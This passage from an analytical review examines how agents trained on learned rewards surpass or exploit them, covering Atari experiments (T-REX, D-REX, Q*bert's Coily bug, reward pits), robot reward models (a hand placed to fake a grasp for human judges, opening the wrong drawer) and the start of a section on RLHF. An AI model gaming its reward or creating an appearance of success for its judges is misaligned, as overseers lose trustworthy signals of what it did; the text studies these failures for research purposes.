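Errors like this can easily go unnoticed in ordinary play, where a player who approaches a key usually takes it. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true reward on the play of a successfully trained agent, which had not learned to exploit the learned reward. The two rewards generally agreed well over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, especially the longer ones.

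The size of a reward is also hard to infer from comparisons. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if the judge happens to compare these clips with others of intermediate value. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye make this worse because they rarely award points, so in many pairs neither clip contains any reward and the judge marks them as equal.

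The reward model's training loss did not indicate whether an agent would exploit the learned reward. When the judge marks two clips as equal, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so even perfect predictions leave some loss. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the training loss stayed fairly close to the minimum that the labels allowed. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet that agent beat its demonstrator. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The reward model missed these small differences but detected crashes, which matter much more.

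*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had anticipated this kind of failure two years earlier, warning that a learned reward with many inputs may be vulnerable if it is pathologically high along even one dimension. An agent that searches for high reward needs to find only one such dimension.

### Exploits that came from human labels

When people supplied the labels, agents exploited the learned reward in other ways too. Human labels gave clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

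In Breakout and Pong, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball past and losing a life in Breakout or a point in Pong, because the ball is easy to hit when play restarts. The Pong agents of Christiano and colleagues had exploited their reward in the opposite way, by never letting the rally end.

The way the contractors judged clips may have contributed. They were supposed to consider only what they could see in the clip, and a 1.7-second clip is often long enough to show a hit but not a point. Christiano and colleagues also told their contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Under that rule, an easy hit after a dropped ball looks as good as a hit during a long rally. A contractor who sees the drop should mark the clip down, but most clips of the easy hit will not include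 the drop.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors' penalty for dying made the agent passive. Ibarz and colleagues also added random errors to the synthetic labels, at a rate similar to the contractors'. This made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The poor result in that game therefore has at least two causes, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

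The contractors also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, probably because the reward model receives only four successive frames. It cannot distinguish an agent that reaches a corridor for the first time from one that has walked up and down it fifty times, so the agent can keep earning a reward meant for progress by returning to the same screen.

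Yet such encouragement sometimes worked well. In the Enduro experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents rarely overtook another car by chance, so they learned almost nothing from synthetic labels. Human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outscored one trained on the true score. Human labels also worked better than synthetic ones in the Beam Rider experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Agents are probably less likely to get stuck earning reward for partial progress in Enduro, because a car that keeps gaining on the one in front eventually passes it.

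### Does online feedback prevent exploitation?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

With online feedback, if an agent starts to stand beside a key, clips of it standing there soon appear among those the judge compares. The judge rates them no higher than other clips in which nothing happens, so the reward model learns to predict a lower reward for them, and the agent no longer gains from standing there. Ibarz and colleagues saw signs of this in their online runs. The score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Agents evidently still found exploits, but online feedback often kept them from continuing.

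The correction can be slow, however, because the judge receives fewer comparisons as training goes on. The published schedule works out at roughly 50 new comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start but only about five, or ten clips, at the end. The program picks clips at random, so at that final rate an exploit that takes up 1% of the agent's play would appear in about one clip per million steps. An exploit that dominates the agent's play would appear in nearly every comparison. Human judges add a further delay, because the agent plays about 1.2 million steps between batches of their labels.

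The experiment with frozen reward models is weaker evidence for online feedback than it first appears. The published curves show only one run for each of the three games, so they do not show how often the collapse happens. The experiment also stopped the feedback and started a new agent at the same time, so either change could have caused the collapse. The new agent may have gone through stages of play that the original one never did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites later work in which learned rewards failed to train new agents from scratch. Continuing to train the original agent on its own frozen reward model would have separated the two explanations.

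It is hard to blame the collapses on freezing alone, because T-REX's reward models were frozen too. T-REX beat its best demonstration in all six of the games it attempted where Ibarz and colleagues report no collapse with a frozen reward model. It failed in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where they do report collapse, and was not tested on Private Eye, where they also report it. The kind of game therefore seems to matter a great deal.

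T-REX also had weaker demonstrations to beat, so its score of −2 in Pong counted as a success, though it would look like a failure next to the 19 points that Ibarz and colleagues achieved. An agent that learns from weak play can exploit its reward to some extent and still count as a success.

The range of play covered by the reward model's training comparisons also matters. In Pong, Christiano and colleagues got endless volleys when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. Ibarz and colleagues trained a new Pong agent with a frozen reward model that had received comparisons throughout a successful run, and the agent did not collapse. Both reward models were fixed while the agent trained, and the one whose comparisons included good play worked better. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different learning algorithms.

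Online feedback also has limits that the frozen experiments could not reveal. The agents that dropped the ball, sat still or fell into reward pits all received online feedback. Ibarz and colleagues attributed these failures to a difference between what the contractors wanted and what the game rewards, rather than to loopholes in the reward model. Either way, the agents kept earning learned reward with poor play. If a judge consistently prefers clips of easy hits, collecting more labels can reinforce the problem. But the Pong agents improved significantly when the contractors supplied more comparisons.

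In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface regularly for air, and no agent in any version of the experiment learned to do this, even with a judge that made no mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which an agent could make up for by shooting enemies instead of surfacing. The comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than for shooting. Adding more labels had no clear effect on the score. In Private Eye, too, agents with online synthetic labels did worse than simple imitation unless they also had the automatic labels from demonstrations, although the paper does not attribute this to exploitation.

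The case for online feedback may be even weaker for agents that plan. An agent that learns by trial and error has to perform an exploit many times before learning to repeat it, so the judge has a chance to see it. A planning agent can use the reward model to search through possible actions and carry out an exploit the first time it finds one. *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that exploitation could be a fundamental problem for such agents rather than a small technical one, even if the judge is perfect and the reward model trains alongside the agent. The post is much less certain that the argument applies to agents that do not plan.

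One alternative is to look for exploits before the agent acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that generates imaginary behaviour with a high predicted reward and asks a person to judge it. In a simple navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal region. Reward models trained with the other methods tested wrongly predicted that continuing up and to the right, past the goal, was also good. The new method showed the person examples of this behaviour, and its reward model rarely mistook a neutral or unsafe position for a good one.

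## How much do the record game scores show?

The largest gain over a demonstrator in these Atari experiments came in Q\*bert, where the T-REX agent scored 32,346 points after learning from recordings that reached at most 800. The agent used a trick that appeared in none of the recordings, and its learned reward predicted the game score poorly.

### How the agent scored its points

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, which change colour when the character lands on them. A round ends when every cube has the right colour. The manual for the Atari 2600 version, Parker Brothers' *Q-bert* (1983), lists 25 points for each cube, 500 for luring the main enemy, a snake called Coily that chases the character, off the pyramid, and 3,100 for completing a round. A best score of 800 therefore means that no demonstration completed a round. A player could score 800 by changing 20 cubes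 and catching Sam, a harmless character worth 300 points.

According to the manual, the only way to get rid of Coily is to wait until he is close and then hop onto a flying disc beside the pyramid, so that he falls. A player who hops off the edge without a disc loses a life. Brown and colleagues found that the trained agent had learned a repeatable way to make Coily jump off the edge. At 500 points each, about 65 such falls would account for the agent's whole score.

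*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes what is probably the same trick in more detail. Its agents had no demonstrations or learned reward. They trained on the game score itself with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy and combines the versions that score best. One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the round. Again and again, it waited until the enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed.

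Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain a new one. That seems to conflict with the manual, which says that players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) give a simpler explanation, that the trick is a known bug in which the game does not count the jump as a lost life, so a player can repeat it indefinitely. Their explanation appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes to which Chrabaszcz and Hutter contributed.

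The D-REX agent scored 22,544 in Q\*bert by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. They do not identify the loophole. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second bug, in which the game fails to advance after the first round, the platforms blink, and the score quickly climbs to nearly a million. The D-REX score is far below that, so the agent more likely used the trick with Coily.

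### Did the learned reward lead the agent to the trick?

The T-REX reward model had learned something sensible about Q\*bert. When Brown and colleagues searched for the screen with the highest predicted reward, they found one from the second level, which no demonstration had reached. But over whole games, the predicted return correlated only weakly with the score, so it is doubtful that the agent scored so highly because the reward model had learned the game well.

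The results from different training data strengthen this doubt:

| What the agent learned from | Best recording | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX: a program's recordings, ranked by true score | 800 | 32,346 |
| T-REX: the same recordings, ranked by crowdworkers | 800 | 66,082 |
| T-REX: novice players' recordings, ranked by true score | 875 | 6,869 |
| D-REX: a program's recordings, ranked by added noise | 850 | 22,544 |
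| Constant reward for every step, no recordings | – | 17,074 |

The crowdworkers got about a quarter of their labels wrong, yet the agent trained on them scored twice as high as the one trained on the true ranking. The novices' recordings were about as good as the program's and were correctly ranked, but they led to a score only a fifth as high. The score seems to depend mostly on whether an agent finds the trick and how reliably it can repeat it, since the label errors should have lowered the score if it measured how well the reward model had captured the game. But Brown and colleagues describe the trick only for the agent that scored 32,346 points, so the other two T-REX agents may have played differently.

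The agents may have learned the trick because it helped them survive. The learned rewards of T-REX and D-REX are positive at every step, so a longer game nearly always earns more reward. If the agent does not lose a life by jumping, luring Coily off the edge removes the main threat and lets the game continue. According to the manual, enemies become faster and more frequent as the rounds progress, so an agent rewarded for long games may do better by staying in an early round and repeating the trick. The points would then be a by-product of survival. The score of 17,074 under a constant reward fits this explanation, although Brown and colleagues do not report how that agent earned its points.

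### Surpassing, exploitation or both?

By game score, the T-REX agent surpassed its demonstrator, scoring 40 times as many points as the best recorded demonstration. It also did not exploit the learned reward in the sense used so far, because its true return was high.

The answer is probably different if the standard is what the game's designers intended. One measure of this is the number of rounds completed, which was zero in every demonstration. Brown and colleagues do not report this number for their agent. If it never finished the first round, like the agent of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, it only tied with the demonstrator. It would also have exploited the learned reward, by collecting a high predicted return for play that achieved nothing the designers wanted.

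The manual does not settle which standard is right. It gives the object of the game as "to score as many points as possible by changing the color of the cubes". An agent that lures Coily off the edge 65 times scores points, but not by changing the color of the cubes. Luring Coily is a legitimate tactic that the manual lists as a way to score, though the designers evidently did not intend players to earn those points without needing a disc or losing a life.

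T-REX is supposed to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do. Here the demonstrator was a program trained to maximise points, so by its objective the trick is better play. It is less clear whether the trick counts as better play for the crowdworkers, who judged the play by a short description of the game's goal. They never saw the trick, because the recordings did not contain it. Brown and colleagues could have tested the crowdworkers' preference by showing them a video of the agent with 66,082 points next to one of a player completing a round, but they report no such test.

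Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the trick by training on the real score, so even a reward model that matched the score perfectly would reward exploiting the bug. The game score is a handwritten reward that stands in for what the designers wanted, so agents can exploit it too. In Q\*bert, the score is therefore a poor test of whether a learned reward has captured the intended task.

Researchers have handled such bugs differently. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. In one room on each level, the agent can jump left from a rope and hit the platform of a rolling skull, losing a key but gaining an unintended reward. The paper's program checks whether the agent is in this room and whether the screen shows the jump. If the agent scores points while both are true, the program flags them as an exploit and abandons that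 line of play. This holds the agent to intended play, but someone has to notice the bug first.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues included the Q\*bert score in their table but left it out of their average. That average shows D-REX improving on the best demonstration by 39% across six Atari games. Including Q\*bert would raise it to 398%. Even the 39% is hard to interpret, because it includes a 168% fall on Pong, where scores can be negative and percentage changes mean little.

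### How low was the bar?

In most of these experiments, the experimenters deliberately chose weak demonstrators. For D-REX, Brown and colleagues picked partly trained agents that played much better than chance but much worse than the same algorithm fully trained on the true score. For T-REX, they normally saved a policy every 50 training updates, but every five in Seaquest because the algorithm became good at that game too quickly. Beating such a demonstrator shows that an agent can improve on an early stage of ordinary training, but not that it plays well by human standards.

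The expert game tester who made the recordings for Ibarz and colleagues set a much higher standard than the T-REX demonstrations in most games. In Q\*bert the expert averaged 89,210 points and never scored below 80,700. The best T-REX demonstration scored less than 1% of the expert's average in Q\*bert and Seaquest, 8% in Beam Rider, 13% in Enduro and 19% in Hero. The T-REX demonstrations reached a similar level only in Breakout and Pong, which the expert played poorly.

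Seven of the eight T-REX games also appear in the expert's recordings. The T-REX agent beat the expert's average in two of them, Breakout and Pong, and the expert's best game only in Breakout. In Q\*bert, even with the trick, it scored 32,346 points, 36% of the expert's average. The comparison is rough because the two teams did not set up the games in exactly the same way. It also puts T-REX at a disadvantage, because T-REX had no recordings of good play to learn from. In Enduro, for example, its best recording scored 84, but its agent reached 587, or 92% of the expert's average.

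A strong demonstrator is hard to beat even with the true reward. Brown and colleagues point out that the algorithm Ibarz and colleagues built their agents on surpassed its best human demonstration in only 14 of 41 Atari games when trained on the real game score. An agent's failure to surpass an expert is therefore weak evidence that its learned reward is bad, just as surpassing a beginner is weak evidence that the reward is good.

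### The best of three runs

Training the same agent twice can give very different results, because chance affects the network's starting values and the actions the agent tries. Brown and colleagues reported only the best of their three runs per game, while Ibarz and colleagues reported the average of three runs and how much the scores varied.

Reporting the best run can make an unreliable method look dependable. Suppose that a method beats its demonstrator in one run out of three. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is

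1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

so it would appear to succeed in about 70% of games.

Scores in Q\*bert can differ enormously between runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published all three of their longer runs with the same settings, which averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. If they had reported only the best run, the score would have been about 16 times the middle one. Even the best policy was erratic, scoring low in 22 of its 30 test games.

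Brown and colleagues used the true score to choose the best run. In practice, someone with three trained agents and no score would have to watch them play or trust the predicted return, which was a poor guide in Q\*bert.

The choice of demonstrator score partly offsets this advantage, because the agent's average over 20 or 30 games is compared with the demonstrator's single best game. A demonstrator with the same average skill as the agent would usually beat the agent's average at least once by luck.

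### What the survival control rules out

In the control experiment for D-REX, an agent earned 1 point of reward for every step. The set-up was otherwise the same as in the main experiment, so comparing the two should be fairer than comparing D-REX with the demonstrator. The table shows how far each agent's score was above or below the average demonstration's, and how much of the D-REX gain an agent achieved with the constant reward alone.

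| Game | D-REX | Constant reward | Share of the D-REX gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | +5,696 | +4,060 | 71% |
| Breakout | +60.2 | +34.4 | 57% |
| Enduro | +162.4 | −85.5 | none |
| Pong | −13.2 | −9.0 | no gain |
| Q\*bert | +21,774 | +16,304 | 75% |
| Seaquest | +277 | −523 | none |
| Space Invaders | +584 | +86 | 15% |

In Space Invaders, as in Enduro and Seaquest, the experiment rules out a simple survival bonus as the explanation for most of the gain. In Q\*bert, Beam Rider and Breakout, the constant reward produced more than half of the improvement, so survival could still be the main cause. Brown and colleagues argue that D-REX must have learned more than survival because it outscored the constant reward in every game except Pong. That is reasonable, but the extra 5,470 points in Q\*bert may only mean that the D-REX agent was better at repeating the loophole. Each score comes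 from one selected run, so the difference could also be due to chance in training.

In Enduro and Seaquest, the recordings of idle play that D-REX ranked last may also have helped it succeed where the constant reward failed. A fairer control would have combined the constant reward with a penalty for inactivity. However, T-REX had no such recordings, and its agents still beat the best demonstration in both games.

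## What happened when robots were trained on learned rewards?

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Ant, which has four. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

### Running further than the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues again used a partly trained PPO agent as the demonstrator and ranked its demonstrations by their true return. To vary the quality of the demonstrations, they first used only the worst recordings from the agent's training and then repeated the experiment with better ones included. The table gives the distances. Those for T-REX are averages over 25 trials from five training runs, whereas its Atari scores came from the best run.

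| Robot | Recordings used | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
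| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and on Hopper it twice came close to the distance reached by an agent trained on the true reward. On HalfCheetah, the result depended heavily on the demonstrator. The robot crawls in the worst demonstrations, and the agent that learned from them also crawled, but faster. The agent that learned from the best demonstrations ran much better, but still covered 28% less distance than an agent trained on the true reward.

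Brown and colleagues combined the learned reward with a standard penalty for large joint torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. An agent trained on this penalty alone did not move forward, so the progress must have come from the learned reward. However, the penalty may have prevented some violent movements that the learned reward would have allowed, and Brown and colleagues do not report a run without the penalty.

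Ant is the clear failure. With the better recordings, the agent covered 7.3 units, while its best demonstration covered 54.6 and a method that simply imitated the recordings covered 26.6. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a weaker correlation between predicted and true returns on Ant. They do not report the trained agent's predicted return, so it is unclear whether the agent exploited the learned reward or failed to maximise it. One possible cause is that Ant's true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so a ranking by true return favours balance as well as distance, much as with the walker that could earn its reward by standing still.

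Christiano and colleagues trained Ant, a simulated robot, with 700 human comparisons collected while the agent was learning. They asked the judges to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. This preference helped the robot learn to walk, and the agent did significantly better than one trained on synthetic labels. Across the eight simulated robot tasks they tried, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

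T-REX also worked when Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by the order in which the demonstrator produced them during its training, instead of by true return. HalfCheetah reached 154.7 with its best set of recordings, slightly further than before, but Ant reached only 1.3 with its better set.

### Why an imitator also improved on Hopper

D-REX, which ranks recordings by how much noise a program added to them, had mixed results on robots. On HalfCheetah, Brown and colleagues started from a demonstration with a return of 188, and the agent reached 973. On Hopper, the best demonstration had a return of 1,168 and the agent averaged 2,072, but with a standard deviation of 1,574. Both results come from the best of three training runs.

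GAIL, which is trained only to imitate, scored 2,700 on Hopper, beating both the demonstrator and D-REX. In the T-REX experiments, it also beat the best demonstration in all three Hopper cases, but not on either of the other robots. The survival bonus of adversarial imitation again seems to be the reason. A Hopper episode normally ends when the robot falls, so the bonus rewards staying up, and a one-legged robot that stays up longer usually travels further too. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early, so the bonus would not help there. Gains on Hopper are therefore weaker evidence than gains on HalfCheetah that a method has inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

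### Measuring how much the noise costs

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this leaves out. Suppose that three recordings have predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, from least to most noise. If r₁ and r₃ stay fixed, the part of the Bradley-Terry loss that depends on r₂ is

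− log [exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))] − log [exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))]

The loss is smallest when the two gaps are equal, which puts the middle return exactly halfway:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

This result does not depend on the exact amount of noise in each recording. If two recordings had 0% and 100% noise, the third would get the same return with 1% noise as with 50%.

To see how noise really affects performance, Chen and colleagues added it to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Typically a little noise did little harm, performance then fell steeply, and further noise made almost no difference. An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, fitted this pattern almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. With η for the amount of noise, the curve is

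σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness, and x₀ and y₀ its position. Their method, SSRR, uses it as follows:

1. Adversarial imitation, similar to GAIL, produces a first policy and a rough reward function from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues add noise during this stage too, so that the rough reward is less misleading on clumsy behaviour.
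2. The program runs the policy with different amounts of noise and scores each recording with the rough reward.
3. It fits the S-shaped curve to these scores, which smooths out some of the rough reward's errors.
4. A new reward model learns to give each recording the return that the curve predicts for its noise level.
5. A new agent trains on this reward model.

The next table gives the true returns in simulation.

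| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots, including Ant. But Chen and colleagues learned five reward functions for each method and trained the agent on the one that correlated best with the true reward, which would be unknown in practice. This selection probably helped SSRR only slightly, because its five correlations were close together, averaging between 0.94 and 0.97 with standard deviations of at most 0.025. These correlations do not show how much the trained agents would have varied.

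### A table-tennis stroke learned from five weak ones

Chen and colleagues also taught a physical robot arm to return a table-tennis ball with topspin, the forward spin that makes a ball drop sharply. A machine fed the ball at a constant speed and angle. A person guided the arm through five deliberately mediocre strokes, which were slow, put little spin on the ball and only narrowly got it over the net.

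The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster on average, at 162 pixels per second in the camera image, up from 123. The ball's downward acceleration, which depends on gravity and air resistance as well as spin, rose by 14%. Chen and colleagues estimated that topspin itself increased by 40%.

These averages come from ten successful strokes, and the robot succeeded only 75% of the time. If a failed stroke counts as a speed of zero, the robot's average falls to about 121 pixels per second, no better than the demonstrations. So it had not clearly become a better player, even though its successful strokes were faster. It was much more reliable than the policy from plain adversarial imitation, which succeeded 20% of the time.

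The learned reward also overrated the imitation policy. The policy's recorded strokes averaged 73.7 on SSRR's reward, significantly more than the demonstrations' 61.8. Yet its returns were slower on average, and neither their speed nor their spin differed significantly from the demonstrator's. The reward still ranked the best strokes highest, with the trained robot scoring 86.3.

### Routes that the operator could not show

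Equipment can also hold back a skilled demonstrator. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people controlled a simulated robot arm with a gamepad that moved it along only one axis at a time. The arm could move diagonally, so the demonstrated routes to the goal were slower than necessary.

Li and colleagues therefore reward progress towards the goal and ignore the operator's actions. Their reward model gives each state s a number f(s) for its closeness to the goal. In a demonstration, a state n steps before the end has the target δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. If δ is 0.95, the goal has the value 1, a state ten steps earlier 0.60, and one thirty steps earlier 0.21. The agent's reward for each move is the change in this number:

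reward = f(next state) − f(current state)

The sum of these rewards over a trajectory equals the value of the last state minus the value of the first. An agent therefore gains nothing by hovering near the goal or moving back and forth, as long as the reward model stays the same. This rules out exploits in which an agent keeps earning reward by standing beside a key.

An earlier version of this method pushed the value of every state that the agent visited towards zero. This keeps the reward model from overvaluing unfamiliar states, but it also undervalues shortcuts. Li and colleagues make an exception for states that the agent passes through between two states whose values the model predicts confidently. They measure confidence by running the model several times with random parts switched off and checking how closely its predictions agree. Suppose an agent leaves the demonstrated route thirty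 steps from the goal and rejoins it four moves later, ten steps from the goal. The state halfway along the shortcut then gets the value for twenty steps, 0.36, instead of zero.

In a simple grid, the demonstrator could not move diagonally and took 32 steps. The agent averaged 25.2 steps, close to the shortest possible route of 24, and none of the other methods tested beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the agent averaged 103 steps and the demonstrator 264. The agent reached the goal in every trial, compared with 69% for GAIL and 12% for behavioural cloning. The earlier version of the method averaged 113 steps in the maze, so most of the gain there came from rewarding progress. In the grid, the new rule for shortcuts was essential.

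The rule can also cause failure. When Li and colleagues used the estimated shortcut values from the start of training, a simulated arm never learned to pick up an object, because the reward model was assigning values to routes before it had a sound basis for them. They solved the problem by introducing the estimates gradually.

Li and colleagues trained a policy in simulation on 550 demonstrations and transferred it to a real arm, which grasped and lifted a cube in 12 seconds. A behavioural clone took 100 seconds because it copied the operator's separate movements. Li and colleagues give no success rate for the physical arm and no time for the operator, so the result shows that the policy was much faster than the clone but not how reliable it was. The task was also fairly controlled. The cube started in one of three positions, and the robot received its coordinates instead of camera images,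 so it did not have to judge a grasp by sight.

### The false grasp

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot had to grasp an object while people compared video clips of its attempts. Because people judged by sight, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The judges could not see depth in the flat image from a single camera, so a hand in front of an object could look like a hand grasping it. Judges who preferred clips with an apparent grasp therefore rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the reward model accurately learned this mistaken preference. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

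The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the true reward because a judge watching a video cannot see torques either. This made the comparison with the true reward fairer, but a robot could also strain its joints without losing any reward. Brown and colleagues avoided that risk when they trained robots with T-REX by adding the penalty by hand.

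### Opening the wrong drawer

Recent robot reward models are large neural networks that replace the human judge by scoring camera images against a written instruction. One model can score many tasks, so engineers do not need to collect new comparisons for each. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models: Robometer, which learned partly from comparisons between robot trajectories, and RoboReward-8B, which rates progress from 1 to 5.

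In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot started with a policy trained by imitation, then practised for 40 rounds of 126 attempts while a frozen reward model scored the results. Separate runs instead used the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. The researchers then tested some of the trained policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one.

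| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

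Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled and became more common than successes. The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement. Luo and colleagues found the problem because they also recorded which drawer had moved, information that the reward model did not receive.

Ordinary tests of the reward model missed it too. Given one random success and one random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved very little in about five-sixths of all failures, and these were easy to recognise.

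Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. An outcome becomes more common if its reward is high compared with the outcomes it can replace, even if its reward is no higher than that of success.

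For example, suppose a robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures. If the first two outcomes score 0.6, the others score 0.2 and β is 0.5, the formula gives 27% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 50% other failures. Both kinds of drawer-opening increase because they replace attempts in which the robot did very little. These scores are invented, but the pattern is close to what happened in the simulator.

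Luo and colleagues used a second task to test whether the explanation could predict exploitation. The robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and they predicted the outcome for three arrangements of the cubes before training. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where they expected exploitation and did not increase in the other two.

To fix this, the program redrew the scene after each attempt with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original position, and Robometer scored the redrawn images. Opening the upper drawer no longer appeared in the images, so it earned no credit. The corrected reward needed no human labels, and training on it gave results close to those from training on true task completion. Redrawing is easy in a simulator but would be much harder with video from a real kitchen. The physical arm benefited here because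 all its training had taken place in simulation.

### Rewarding the appearance of progress

Training failed more completely with Robo-Dopamine, another reward model for robots, which estimates how far a task has advanced. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Dream2Reward* to train simulated robots from scratch to close a drawer and, separately, a microwave door. The predicted reward often rose, but the robots learned neither task.

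In the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues found that the 20% of saved policies with the highest predicted rewards succeeded only 0.5% of the time, according to the simulator's record of true success. They attribute this to states that look close to success even though the robot has done the wrong thing. For example, a robot can stall beside its target or push an object past it, and the image may still resemble a late stage of a successful attempt.

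Their alternative scores movements instead of states. A model trained only on successful recordings predicts how the scene should change over the next half second. The reward compares the predicted change with the actual one, using a compressed numerical representation of the images. It is high if the two changes have similar directions and sizes, and low if the robot stalls, overshoots or moves the wrong way. With this reward, the simulated robots almost always succeeded at both tasks. In the microwave task, the saved policies with the highest predicted rewards succeeded every time.

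The differences were smaller on physical robots. Zhang and colleagues had each reward model score the same recordings of four kitchen and packing tasks, half from people and half from a policy that imitated them. The scores then guided that policy towards better actions, without any further practice on the robot. Over 200 trials, the policy alone succeeded 17% of the time. This rose to 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine, 28% with Robometer and 34.5% with the new reward. Robo-Dopamine's 5.5-point gain could be due to chance. Still, it had failed completely in simulation and did no visible harm here, perhaps because the robots could not practise and discover behaviour that it wrongly scored highly.

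*Large Reward Models* (2026) also reports gains from using a learned reward to decide how strongly a robot should imitate each part of its recordings. This method beat ordinary imitation in all four real-world tasks tested, on two types of robot. In both papers, however, the improvement is over a policy that imitated people, which is a much lower standard than the people themselves. All 200 human demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues used were successful, while their best robot policy failed in nearly two-thirds of its trials.

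## What happened when language models were trained on learned rewards?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, each token is an action, and a finished answer is a trajectory. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the examples the model imitates. Text has no built-in score as a game does, so experimenters usually have to ask people how good an answer is.

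### Imitation, comparison and reinforcement

Most of these experiments used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages:

1. A model that has already learned from a large body of general text trains to predict the demonstrator's examples, token by token. This is behavioural cloning.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
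3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each finished answer, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely.
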